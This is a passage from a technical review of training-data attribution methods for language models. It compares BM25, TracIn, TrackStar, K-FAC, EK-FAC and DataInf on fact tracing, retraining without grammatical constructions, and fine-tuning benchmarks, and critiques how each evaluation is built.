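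Damping may explain part of the contrast. An error in K-FAC's eigenvalues has little effect where the curvature is far below the damping, but without damping the full error carries over to the inverse Hessian. The tests also differ, since finding sentences with the right construction is easier than predicting how 100 retrained models will rank. A method can find the right kind of sentence even if its scores are quite inaccurate.

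## Tracing facts to the text that states them

In fact tracing, a method succeeds if it finds training texts that state the same fact as the model. In tests with real facts, a word search that doesn't use the model has beaten every gradient method tested, with or without a curvature matrix. But the texts it finds have less effect on the model's answer than those found by a gradient method.

### Mean reciprocal rank and recall

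Each method ranks the candidate texts for every fact. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is one divided by the position of the highest-ranked text that states the fact, averaged over all the facts. Suppose the first correct text comes 1st for one fact, 4th for another and 50th for a third. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25 and 0.02, so the MRR is 0.42. If the text for the third fact fell from 50th place to 1,000th, the MRR would drop by less than 0.01, because nearly all of the score depends on the first few places.

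Recall@10 has two versions. One is the share of facts with at least one correct text in the top ten, which is two thirds in the example. The other is the share of a fact's correct texts that reach the top ten. On this second version, a fact with 100 correct texts scores only 0.1 even when all of the top ten are correct.

### BM25

The usual baseline is BM25, a formula from 1990s search research that scores a text by the words it shares with the query:

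$$\text{BM25}(q,z)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,L(z)/\bar L\right)+f(z,t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $N_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $f(z,t)$ how often $t$ occurs in the text $z$, $L(z)$ the length of $z$ and $\bar L$ the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. Rare words add more to the score, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and longer texts score lower for the same matches.

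Suppose that in a million texts, "ethanol" occurs in 1,000, "boils" in 10,000 and "78" in 20,000. The logarithms of their inverse frequencies are 6.9, 4.6 and 3.9. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and texts of average length, a word that occurs once counts once, and a word that occurs twelve times counts 2.2 times. For the query "ethanol boils at 78", the textbook page scores 15.4 if it uses each of these three words once. The forum post that gives the boiling point as 100 °C scores 11.5, and the weather report that contains "78" twelve times scores 8.7. The whisky article scores 0 because it uses "alcohol" and "boiling" instead of the query's words.

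BM25 does well at fact tracing because texts that state the same fact usually share names. But it produces the same ranking for every model, including one that wasn't trained on the texts, so it can't measure what a particular model learned from them.

### The 2022 benchmark

To get facts whose source they knew, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-base, a 580-million-parameter multilingual model that fills gaps in text, on sentences that state facts (*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, 2022). They used as queries only the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning (the answer was not among its top three guesses) and right afterwards.

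The FTRACE-TREx dataset consists of sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labelled with the facts they state. Each of its 1.56 million training examples is a sentence with a name blanked out. The queries are short templates such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", where the answer is the BBC.

Scoring every example for every query would have taken too much computation, so the gradient methods ranked a small set of candidates. The set contained all the correct texts, BM25's top 100, 100 texts with the same answer and 100 random ones. Leaving out wrong candidates cannot lower a method's MRR, so a method that loses to BM25 on this set would also lose in a full search.

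Akyürek and colleagues judged that influence functions required too much computation and tested TracIn instead. Their version compares gradients by cosine, rescales them with the running averages kept by the optimiser (Adafactor, a relative of Adam) and sums over three checkpoints. They also tested embedding similarity, the cosine between the model's hidden-layer activations for the two texts. The table gives the results for the facts learned in fine-tuning. Recall is the share of a fact's correct texts that reach the top ten.

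| Method | MRR, real facts | Recall@10, real facts | MRR, invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 | 0.877 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.624 | 0.575 | not tested |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 | 0.996 |
| Embeddings, pretrained model | 0.606 | 0.549 | not tested |
| Any text with the same answer | 0.145 | 0.103 | 0.365 |

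On real facts, BM25 had the highest MRR, even though Akyürek and colleagues tuned TracIn and the embeddings but left BM25 at its default settings. TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining than from fine-tuning, which is odd because the model got these facts right only after fine-tuning.

Without gradient normalisation, TracIn's MRR fell by 0.33 with pretraining checkpoints. With fine-tuning checkpoints it fell by 0.03, which is within the noise, although recall fell by 0.11. Using one good checkpoint instead of three made no clear difference to the MRR.

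TracIn and the embeddings both worked best with only the embedding layer, the table at the network's input that turns each word piece into a list of numbers. A text changes only the rows for the word pieces it contains, so two gradients from this layer can overlap only where the texts share word pieces. The best gradient score therefore partly measured word overlap. For the query about Mishal Husain, two of TracIn's top three results were sentences about other people called Husain, a physicist and a man born in Malaysia. Two of BM25's top three results were correct, and the third was about another BBC presenter.

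The invented facts, in the dataset FTRACE-Synth, link 5,000 made-up entities. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which makes word overlap less useful. The model knew none of these facts at first and answered 81% of the queries correctly after fine-tuning. Of TracIn's top ten texts, 99.5% were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. Gradients can therefore trace facts when the model has learned them only from the fine-tuning texts and the wording varies.

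Real facts are harder to trace, partly because the model may have already learned them. A fact with near-zero loss has almost no gradient for TracIn to use, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model could have partly learned even the facts it got wrong.

Park and colleagues reused the benchmark to test TRAK. They describe fact tracing as finding the examples that cause a model to state a fact, although the benchmark only checks whether a text expresses the fact.

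### How TrackStar works

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to a model's entire training set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on two passes through C4, a collection of 365 million English web passages. Their queries were 5,415 facts, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

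Their method, TrackStar, starts from the loss gradient of every parameter outside the embedding layer. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser tracked during training, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix $P$. It then multiplies by the inverse square root of a matrix $R$ and scales the result to length one:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{g_z}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{TrackStar}(q,z)=\frac{G(q)\cdot G(z)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert\,\lVert G(z)\rVert}$$

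The vector $V$ holds the optimiser's running average of each squared gradient entry. $R$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the compressed gradients $\phi$, and it approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, as in TRAK. Without $V$ and the compression, the score would be the preconditioned cosine with $R$ in place of the Hessian. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ also roughly corrects for curvature, because $V$ estimates the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

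With $R$ built from training gradients, the top results were often texts that merely resembled the prompt template. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second matrix, built from the gradients of the queries:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

Suppose the average squared gradient along a direction shared by all the prompts is 100 for the queries and 1 for the training texts, and along another direction it is 1 for both. The training matrix weights the two directions equally. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixed matrix has entries of 90.1 and 1, so it gives the shared direction about 1/90 the weight of the other.

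### The ablation

Chang and colleagues added these parts step by step and ran each version on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, 2.5 of those sentences state each fact. Recall here is the share of facts with at least one correct text in the top ten. The last column shows how many percentage points the probability of the correct answer rises after one training step on a retrieved text.

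| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that state the fact | – | – | 0.52 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with training matrix | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.85 |
| Cosine with optimiser rescaling | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.71 |
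| Cosine with both | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar (both, with mixed matrix) | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90 |

Normalisation accounted for most of the improvement in retrieval, raising the MRR from 0.064 to 0.266. Adding the training matrix raised it by only another 0.024. Rescaling with the optimiser's averages did about as well as using the training matrix, and using both did no better than either alone.

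The mixed matrix then raised the MRR by 0.07, more than the training matrix had. This is weak evidence that curvature helps, because the added part describes the queries, not the training loss. It works more like a search engine giving common words less weight. Chang and colleagues call the mixed matrix a task-specific approximation of the Hessian, but the derivation of the influence function gives no reason to include the queries' gradients.

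TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong candidates per fact, close to Park and colleagues' result. With 19.6 million candidates, its MRR fell to 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to TRAK's lack of normalisation and to its factor for the training example's probability, which it applies once per text instead of once per word piece. Applying the factor per word piece raised the MRR to 0.122. A score on a small candidate set can therefore be a poor guide to performance on a whole corpus.

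*DATE-LM* also found that normalisation helped more than curvature. Its version of FTRACE-TREx has ten supporting texts per fact and 5,000 unrelated texts. For Pythia with a billion parameters, the MRR was 0.680 for BM25, 0.350 for the gradient cosine, 0.197 for EK-FAC and 0.111 for the gradient dot product. For Llama 3.2 of about the same size, the figures were 0.797, 0.265, 0.083 and 0.032, in the same order. EK-FAC, which in its standard form does not scale gradients to length one, beat the dot product on both models but scored well below the cosine. On the Llama model, DataInf had exactly the same scores as the dot product, as expected from its small curvature correction.

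### One training step on the retrieved text

Chang and colleagues measure influence with what they call the tail-patch score. They run one more training step on the finished model, using a single retrieved text and the original settings, and record how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They average this change over the top ten texts for each fact and over all the facts.

On this measure, TrackStar did better than BM25, although BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact. TrackStar's texts raised the probability by 0.90 points and BM25's by 0.41. Even the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 points. TrackStar also led when only the top text counted (1.90 points, against 0.81 for BM25 and 0.89 for a sentence that states the fact) and when the prompts were worded in two other ways.

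The training matrix helped more here than in retrieval. Switching from the dot product to the cosine added 0.30 points, and including the training matrix added another 0.20. The mixed matrix added almost nothing further. This agrees with other evidence that a curvature matrix helps predict changes in the model even when it barely improves the relevance of the results.

The Wikipedia sentences were only a test set. The model had trained on C4, so Chang and colleagues repeated the search on all 365 million C4 passages, storing 87 terabytes of gradients. Nobody has labelled which passages state which facts, so they used another language model to judge. It was wrong on about 12% of the 200 passages checked by hand. Both gradient baselines in this table include the optimiser's rescaling.

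| Method | Rise in probability | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 2.11 | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.95 | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| BM25 | 0.83 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.54 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The dot product almost always returned useless passages, often long, irrelevant ones with large gradients. Without the mixed matrix, cosine similarity achieved 92% of TrackStar's increase in probability.

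The dot product's failure on the probability measure is surprising because it is meant to predict the effect of one training step, and Wei and colleagues found that it usually did so better than the cosine. But they compared at most 100 examples and used full gradients, whereas Chang and colleagues searched millions of texts using compressed gradients. Compression adds a random error to every dot product, and the error grows with the length of the gradient. Among millions of candidates, some long gradients will rank near the top because of this error alone. Chang and colleagues similarly conclude that normalisation removes noise.

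The two measures favour different methods because of how they are built. A text that states the fact almost inevitably shares words with the query, and part of the Wikipedia labelling relied on matching names, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge slightly favours word overlap. The tail-patch score measures the effect of a gradient step, which is close to what a gradient method computes.

The tail-patch score can also be high for texts that give no information about the fact. For the prompt "Présent is in the following language:", the model wrongly answered "English". One of TrackStar's top results for that answer was a page that repeatedly says an entry is only available in English. Training on such a page probably makes "English" more likely after many unrelated prompts.

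### How often EK-FAC ranks the answer near the top

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Before ranking, they divided each document's score by the length of its gradient. They asked each model 40 factual questions and looked for the answers in the top 500 documents (0.01%). They found the answer for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

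Ruis and colleagues think the rate is lower for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened. The documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, so some answers may not have been in it. Both rates are far above those for simple maths problems, where the answer or its steps appeared for 7.4% of the questions with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The influential documents for those problems often showed how to do the calculation, for example with code that computes the slope of a line.

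They did not rank these documents with BM25 or a gradient dot product, but they did compare EK-FAC with the dot product by retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text for three epochs, deleted the 300 examples each method scored highest, and fine-tuned again. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, was 22.15 after random deletion, 22.45 with the dot product and 23.05 with EK-FAC, so the increase over random deletion was three times as large with EK-FAC.

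The gap between EK-FAC and the dot product was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reading-comprehension questions for a single epoch. Deleting 2,000 of the 8,000 examples left accuracy at 0.57 when the examples were chosen at random, 0.43 when chosen by the dot product and 0.38 when chosen by EK-FAC. With 1,000 deleted, the dot product's choices lowered accuracy slightly more than EK-FAC's. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters more over longer training, as the formula for a limited number of steps predicts. Neither test included the gradient cosine, so it is unknown how much normalisation would have narrowed EK-FAC's lead.

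### Whether the text that states a fact taught it

Chang and colleagues found that, for facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that most of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mention only one of its two entities.

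Some of these partial matches plausibly help the model guess. The top passage for the prompt asking where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa) was about another man named Alemayehu, who writes about Ethiopian human rights. A model that has never read about Shumye could still connect the first name with Ethiopia and name its capital. The top passage for the prompt about the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a reader could infer Dutch. Akyürek and colleagues similarly note that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a text that mentions only Honolulu. Retrieval measures count all such texts as errors.

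Other results were plain mistakes. For the question of which city Cadillac was formed in, TrackStar's top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games. Such mistakes explain part of the gap between the texts that TrackStar finds and the texts that state the fact. The gap narrowed as Chang and colleagues used larger models and trained them for longer, which suggests that better models rely more on texts that state the fact.

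A text can state a fact without having taught it to the model, and the tail-patch score can't show whether it did, because it measures what the finished model would still learn from the text. With TrackStar's texts, the score was 0.69 points for facts that the 8-billion-parameter model already got right and 1.42 points for facts that it got wrong.

The invented facts come closest to settling the question, because the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning texts, and the gradient methods traced them to those texts almost perfectly. But each fact had 62 supporting examples on average, so deleting any one example would probably have made little difference.

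## Language models retrained without the relevant text

Nobody can tell from ordinary pretraining data whether a text that states a fact also taught it to the model. To get around this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one language model on a whole corpus and a second on the same corpus minus every sentence with a chosen property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first model probably needed the removed sentences to answer those. Then they checked whether three attribution methods, the gradient cosine, TrackStar and K-FAC, ranked the removed sentences near the top.

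### The full model and the filtered model

The models use the GPT-2 architecture, and the largest has 356 million parameters. They were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The full model and its filtered counterpart started from the same random parameters but were trained on the sentences in different orders.

Four of the properties are grammatical. Each test question is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model is right if it gives that one the higher probability. In sentences with existential "there", English allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". A reflexive pronoun has to match its subject, so "The boy hurt himself" is correct and "The boy hurt herself" is not. Under wh-island effects, a question word can't be separated from its noun, which rules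 out "Which ran girls?" Negative polarity items, such as "anymore" and "ever", normally need a negation or a question.

The last property is a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model has to rank the right answer first among 5 to 60 candidates under three different phrasings. Sindlinger and colleagues used only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. Only 601 of 7,731 facts met this threshold in Common Corpus, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 did.

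For each fact that the full model knew, they removed the sentences that mention both entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one of them, unless that entity has at least 30,000 mentions. In the retraining experiments in *Rewriting History* (2025), documents that don't mention the two entities together also seemed to help the model learn the fact, which is a reason for the extra step.

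The table shows accuracy in percent for the models trained on the most text. The last two columns count the questions that only one of the two models got right.

| Property | Questions | Full model | Filtered model | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 1,000 | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 |
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 |
| Wh-islands | 1,000 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 |
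| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 158 |

Removing the sentences clearly damaged the models' grammar but had much less effect on facts. The last column also gives reason to doubt the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues kept. The two models were trained on their data in different orders, so some of their answers would differ by chance. If chance changes about as many answers in one direction as in the other, more than half of the 52 and 261 facts may have nothing to do with the missing sentences, and no attribution method could trace them there. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the last column differently, suggesting that removing a city also removes it as a wrong answer to other questions. Without Warsaw, for example, the filtered model can more easily pick Prague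 as the Czech capital. Both explanations could be true.

### The contrast score

A sentence like "The boy hurt himself" has many features besides its reflexive. A training sentence can have a similar gradient because it is about a boy, or an injury, or because it is short. To isolate the grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues score each training sentence $z$ against both members of the pair and subtract:

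$$\Delta(z) = \text{score}(s^+, z) - \text{score}(s^-, z)$$

Here $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one. The scores in this example are invented.

| Training sentence | Score for "The boy hurt himself" | Score for "The boy hurt herself" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt his knee. | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| The king crowned himself. | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| The actress taught herself to ride. | 0.14 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

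The knee ranks highest in the first column, but the king ranks highest by the contrast, because the contrast cancels whatever the two test sentences have in common.

Klochkov and Liu suggested that the inverse Hessian helps by giving less weight to what most text has in common. The subtraction in the contrast score already removes much of that for every method, including the gradient cosine, so any advantage K-FAC has on this score must come from what remains.

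The contrast requires a sentence known to be incorrect, which a user tracing an ordinary model output usually doesn't have. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked the training sentences using the correct sentence alone. The results were much the same for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but K-FAC found far fewer of the removed sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items.

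They also compared the average contrast of all the removed sentences with that of the rest. The removed sentences had the higher average for most combinations of method, property and amount of training text. The exceptions were negative polarity items with the gradient cosine, and reflexives with both the gradient cosine and K-FAC. The third sentence in the example suggests why reflexives were an exception. The researchers removed sentences with "herself" as well as those with "himself", and the "herself" sentences lower the average for this test pair.

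### Precision in the top ten

Scoring every sentence would have taken too much computation, so each method ranked a sample of about five million. The table gives the percentage of the top ten that came from the removed sentences, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Questions | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC | K-FAC's lead over the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | 8.8 |
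| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | 16.4 |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 18.4 |

K-FAC was the most precise method on all four grammatical properties. Sindlinger and colleagues call the gradient cosine consistently the weakest, but on wh-islands it was more than twice as precise as TrackStar. Averaged over the four properties, precision was 40.1% for the cosine and 39.6% for TrackStar, so TrackStar's matrix did not improve precision overall.

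TrackStar may have done poorly on wh-islands because its matrix includes query gradients, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. When Chang and colleagues traced facts, the queries shared a prompt template, which was worth suppressing. In a grammar test, the queries also share the construction that the method is supposed to find. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TrackStar beat the cosine on the other three properties.

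On facts, TrackStar did best and the gradient cosine worst, with K-FAC close to TrackStar. Precision reached at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. A sentence counts as a hit only if it mentions both entities, so a sentence about Paris that never mentions France is a miss, even if the researchers had removed it from the filtered model's data. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the entities and 19% mentioned both.

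The filters also affect the percentages. Sindlinger and colleagues checked 100 candidate sentences by hand and found that the wh-island filter caught only 62% of the genuine examples, and that 62% of what it caught was genuine. If a method retrieved only genuine examples, about 62% of them would count as hits, so K-FAC's 50.4% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks. That limit is rough, because K-FAC scored 85.5% on existential "there" even though the filter caught 78% of the genuine examples. Most of the sentences the filters missed were garbled, with missing spaces for example, and such sentences may rarely reach the top ten.

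A method could find sentences with the right construction just because they resemble the test sentence, even if the model learned nothing from them. Sindlinger and colleagues checked for this by comparing K-FAC's precision on pairs the model had learned from the removed sentences with its precision on pairs it had not. Precision was higher on the learned pairs under nearly every definition of learning they tried. For reflexives and wh-islands the difference was small, so resemblance probably explains much of K-FAC's success on them.

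### A word search on reflexives and on facts

BM25, the word search that beat every gradient method at tracing real facts, found the removed sentences for reflexives with 100% precision. This result was almost guaranteed. The contrast cancels the shared words, so BM25 ranks training sentences with "himself" and without "herself" highest, and the filter had removed every sentence with a reflexive by looking for the same words.

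The gradient methods couldn't match words so directly, because Sindlinger and colleagues left out the gradients of the output layer and the embedding layer, which TracIn had relied on to trace facts. K-FAC still seems to have been sensitive to the specific word. When it retrieved a sentence with a reflexive, the reflexive was the same as in the test sentence 96% of the time.

On wh-islands, BM25 was about as precise as K-FAC. It did worse than the best gradient method on the other two grammatical properties and on facts. For facts, contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels "Paris" and leaves only the difference between France and Germany, so BM25 scores any sentence about France about as high as one that mentions both France and Paris. BM25 did much better when it searched for the correct sentence alone, so its weaker result on facts comes mostly from the contrast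 score and doesn't contradict its lead in the earlier fact-tracing tests.

### K-FAC's matrix against the identity

K-FAC and the gradient cosine used the same model and the same sentences, compressed the gradients to the same size and scaled them to length one. They differed only in the matrix, so K-FAC's lead of 9 to 18 points on grammar is evidence that using the identity matrix, as the cosine does, loses useful information. K-FAC needs only one more pass over the sampled sentences than the cosine does.

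This evidence, however, concerns finding relevant text and does not show how well each method predicts the effect of retraining. Removing all the reflexives showed that the model needed sentences with reflexives, but not that the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest mattered more than ten others from the same group. Nobody retrained a model without each method's top choices. This is still stronger evidence than the identical class test, because the researchers confirmed that the model's answers depended on the group, but it is weaker evidence than the LDS.

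Precision in the top ten is also a coarse measure, because two methods can produce largely different rankings and still have similar precision. Sindlinger and colleagues tried three ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC to a small set of queries. One simplifies the query gradients so that many queries fit in memory at once. Its scores for the removed sentences had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other two, yet its precision was at most 6 points below the best.

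Because the experiment scaled every gradient to length one, it provides no evidence about the gradient dot product. The scaling may also have caused some of the misses on facts. Of the top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts, 22% had no finite verb, like a dateline that gives only a city and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, because a single mention of a city makes up most of the gradient of such a short text.

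All the gradients were also heavily compressed. The gradient of a 1,024 by 4,096 weight matrix was reduced to 4,096 numbers, about a thousandth of its size. K-FAC computes its two small matrices before compression, while TrackStar builds its matrix from the compressed gradients, and this difference may explain some of K-FAC's advantage. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software library that Sindlinger and colleagues used, also reports EK-FAC ahead of TrackStar on a fine-tuned GPT-2, with an LDS of 0.257 against 0.184. That test did not compress the gradients in this way for EK-FAC.

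Sindlinger and colleagues set K-FAC's damping to a tenth of the average curvature and tried only one other value, a hundredth. With a sample of 500,000 sentences, K-FAC's average precision was 54.1% with the larger value and 52.7% with the smaller one. More damping might have helped, at least until K-FAC began to behave like the gradient cosine.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed and used only the GPT-2 architecture. K-FAC beat the cosine on all four grammatical properties, so the overall ordering is probably not an accident of one training run. The size of each gap is less certain, especially for the 33 questions about negative polarity items. That set also depends on how one decides which sentence the model prefers. The main comparison used total probabilities, which favour shorter sentences, and only eight of these questions remained after correcting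 for length. For reflexives, the same correction cut the number of questions from 354 to 222 and raised K-FAC's precision from 30.3% to 46.2%, compared with 15.9% for the cosine. The order of the methods stayed the same on every property.

### Sentences outside the removed group

Low precision would count against a method only if the other sentences in its top ten had little effect on the model, and earlier work gives reason to think they do matter. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also removed grammatical constructions from training data and found that models still handled most of them well, so the models must have learned from other sentences. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, most of K-FAC's misses on grammar were related to the construction, as "The boy hurt his knee" is to "The boy hurt himself". For reflexives, precision was higher in the models trained on less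 text, and the larger models drew on more of these related sentences.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether sentences that don't contain a grammatical phenomenon help models learn it. They trained five language models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and used EK-FAC to rank the 2.4 million training sentences for each of 15 phenomena. They set aside the sentences that contain the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from scratch. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop appeared for every phenomenon in all five models and ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

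For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the 60,000 indirect ones. The comparison is not quite even, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by their influence.

The share of direct examples also depends on how narrowly researchers define the phenomenon. Among EK-FAC's top 100 sentences, 90% were direct examples for existential "there" but only 1.4% were for reflexives. Dai and colleagues used the same kind of reflexive test sentences as Sindlinger and colleagues, but they counted a training sentence as direct only if its subject contained a relative clause, which is true of about one sentence in 10,000. Under their rule, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was indirect evidence, but it would have counted as direct in Sindlinger and colleagues'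 experiment, which filtered out every sentence with a reflexive.

Dai and colleagues found that removing the sentences EK-FAC chose did more damage than removing random sentences or those BM25 chose. They did not test gradient cosine, so it is unclear whether the sentences it ranks highly but EK-FAC did not choose matter as much to the model.

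## Fine-tuned language models

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large language model twice to check an attribution score. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a few thousand examples, which makes retraining affordable for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Comparisons in this setting score only the fine-tuning examples, and their results differ on how much curvature information helps. The gradient dot product performed clearly worse than an approximate influence function in a 2023 comparison, while gradient cosine similarity came close to EK-FAC in a 2026 retraining test.

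Most of these experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to each one, and trains only the thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

### When DataInf approaches the dot product

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents an influence function designed for adapters. It averages one matrix inverse per training example instead of inverting the average matrix, so it needs no repeated rounds and never stores a matrix. The two results are the same if all the training gradients are identical, but they can differ greatly otherwise. For a single parameter with a damping of 0.1, the table gives the weight that each method puts on an overlap between two gradients. The dot product is divided by the damping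 so that the columns are comparable.

| Squared training gradients | Exact inverse | DataInf | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Half are 0, half are 2 | 0.91 | 5.24 | 10 |
| 99 in 100 are 0, the other is 100 | 0.91 | 9.90 | 10 |

The average squared gradient is 1 in every row, so the exact weight never changes. DataInf's weight approaches the dot product's as fewer examples use the parameter. Heavy damping also moves DataInf towards the dot product, but Kwon and colleagues used very little. They set each layer's damping to a tenth of the average squared entry of its gradients. In a layer with 10,000 trained parameters, that is a hundred-thousandth of the gradients' average squared length.

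This choice also changes the layers' relative weights, because DataInf divides each layer's score by its damping. If two layers are the same size and one has squared gradients 100 times smaller, that layer counts 100 times as much relative to the other as it would in a plain sum. DataInf can therefore beat the dot product by rebalancing the layers, even if its curvature correction has little effect. Wei and colleagues set the damping to 0.01 instead, which may be why they found that DataInf's scores were almost the same as the dot product's.

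### DataInf against the dot product

Kwon and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough that they could compute the exact inverse of each layer's damped matrix. They used four sentence-classification datasets and flipped 20% of the labels. On one dataset, with adapters of rank 1, the correlation with exact influence was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for ten iterations of LiSSA. The correlations generally fell as the rank rose.

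DataInf detected the flipped labels better than the dot product and LiSSA on all four datasets, and it did about as well as exact influence, sometimes better. If a rough approximation can beat the exact calculation at this task, doing well at it is weak evidence that the inverse is accurate. On one dataset, the dot product was the fastest way to compute 4,500 scores, followed by DataInf at 13 seconds, LiSSA at 70 seconds and the exact inverse at 11,279 seconds.

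Llama-2-13B-chat and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 were then fine-tuned on examples of several known kinds. Each text dataset had ten kinds, with 90 training examples of each. A method did well if it scored the training examples of the query's kind as the most helpful. AUC measures how well the scores separate that kind from the others. Recall is the share of the method's top n choices that are of that kind, where n is the number of such examples in the training set.

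| Task | Dot product, AUC | DataInf, AUC | Dot product, recall | DataInf, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Maths problems, answer only | 0.770 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Maths problems with reasoning | 0.772 | 1.000 | 0.258 | 0.996 |
| Images by style | 0.692 | 0.820 | 0.533 | 0.687 |
| Images by subject | 0.820 | 0.865 | 0.210 | 0.315 |

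The gaps on the maths problems are very large, but they come from a version of the identical class test, which gradient cosine nearly always passed and the dot product often failed. The comparison leaves out cosine, so gradients with large norms may account for some of the dot product's failures. No one retrained the model without the top-ranked training examples.

LiSSA produced invalid values in some runs on these tasks. After Kwon and colleagues rescaled the gradients, its scores were the same as the gradient dot product's. They attribute this to the repeated iterations and the size of the models, but after rescaling, ten iterations may also have been too few for curvature to affect the scores.

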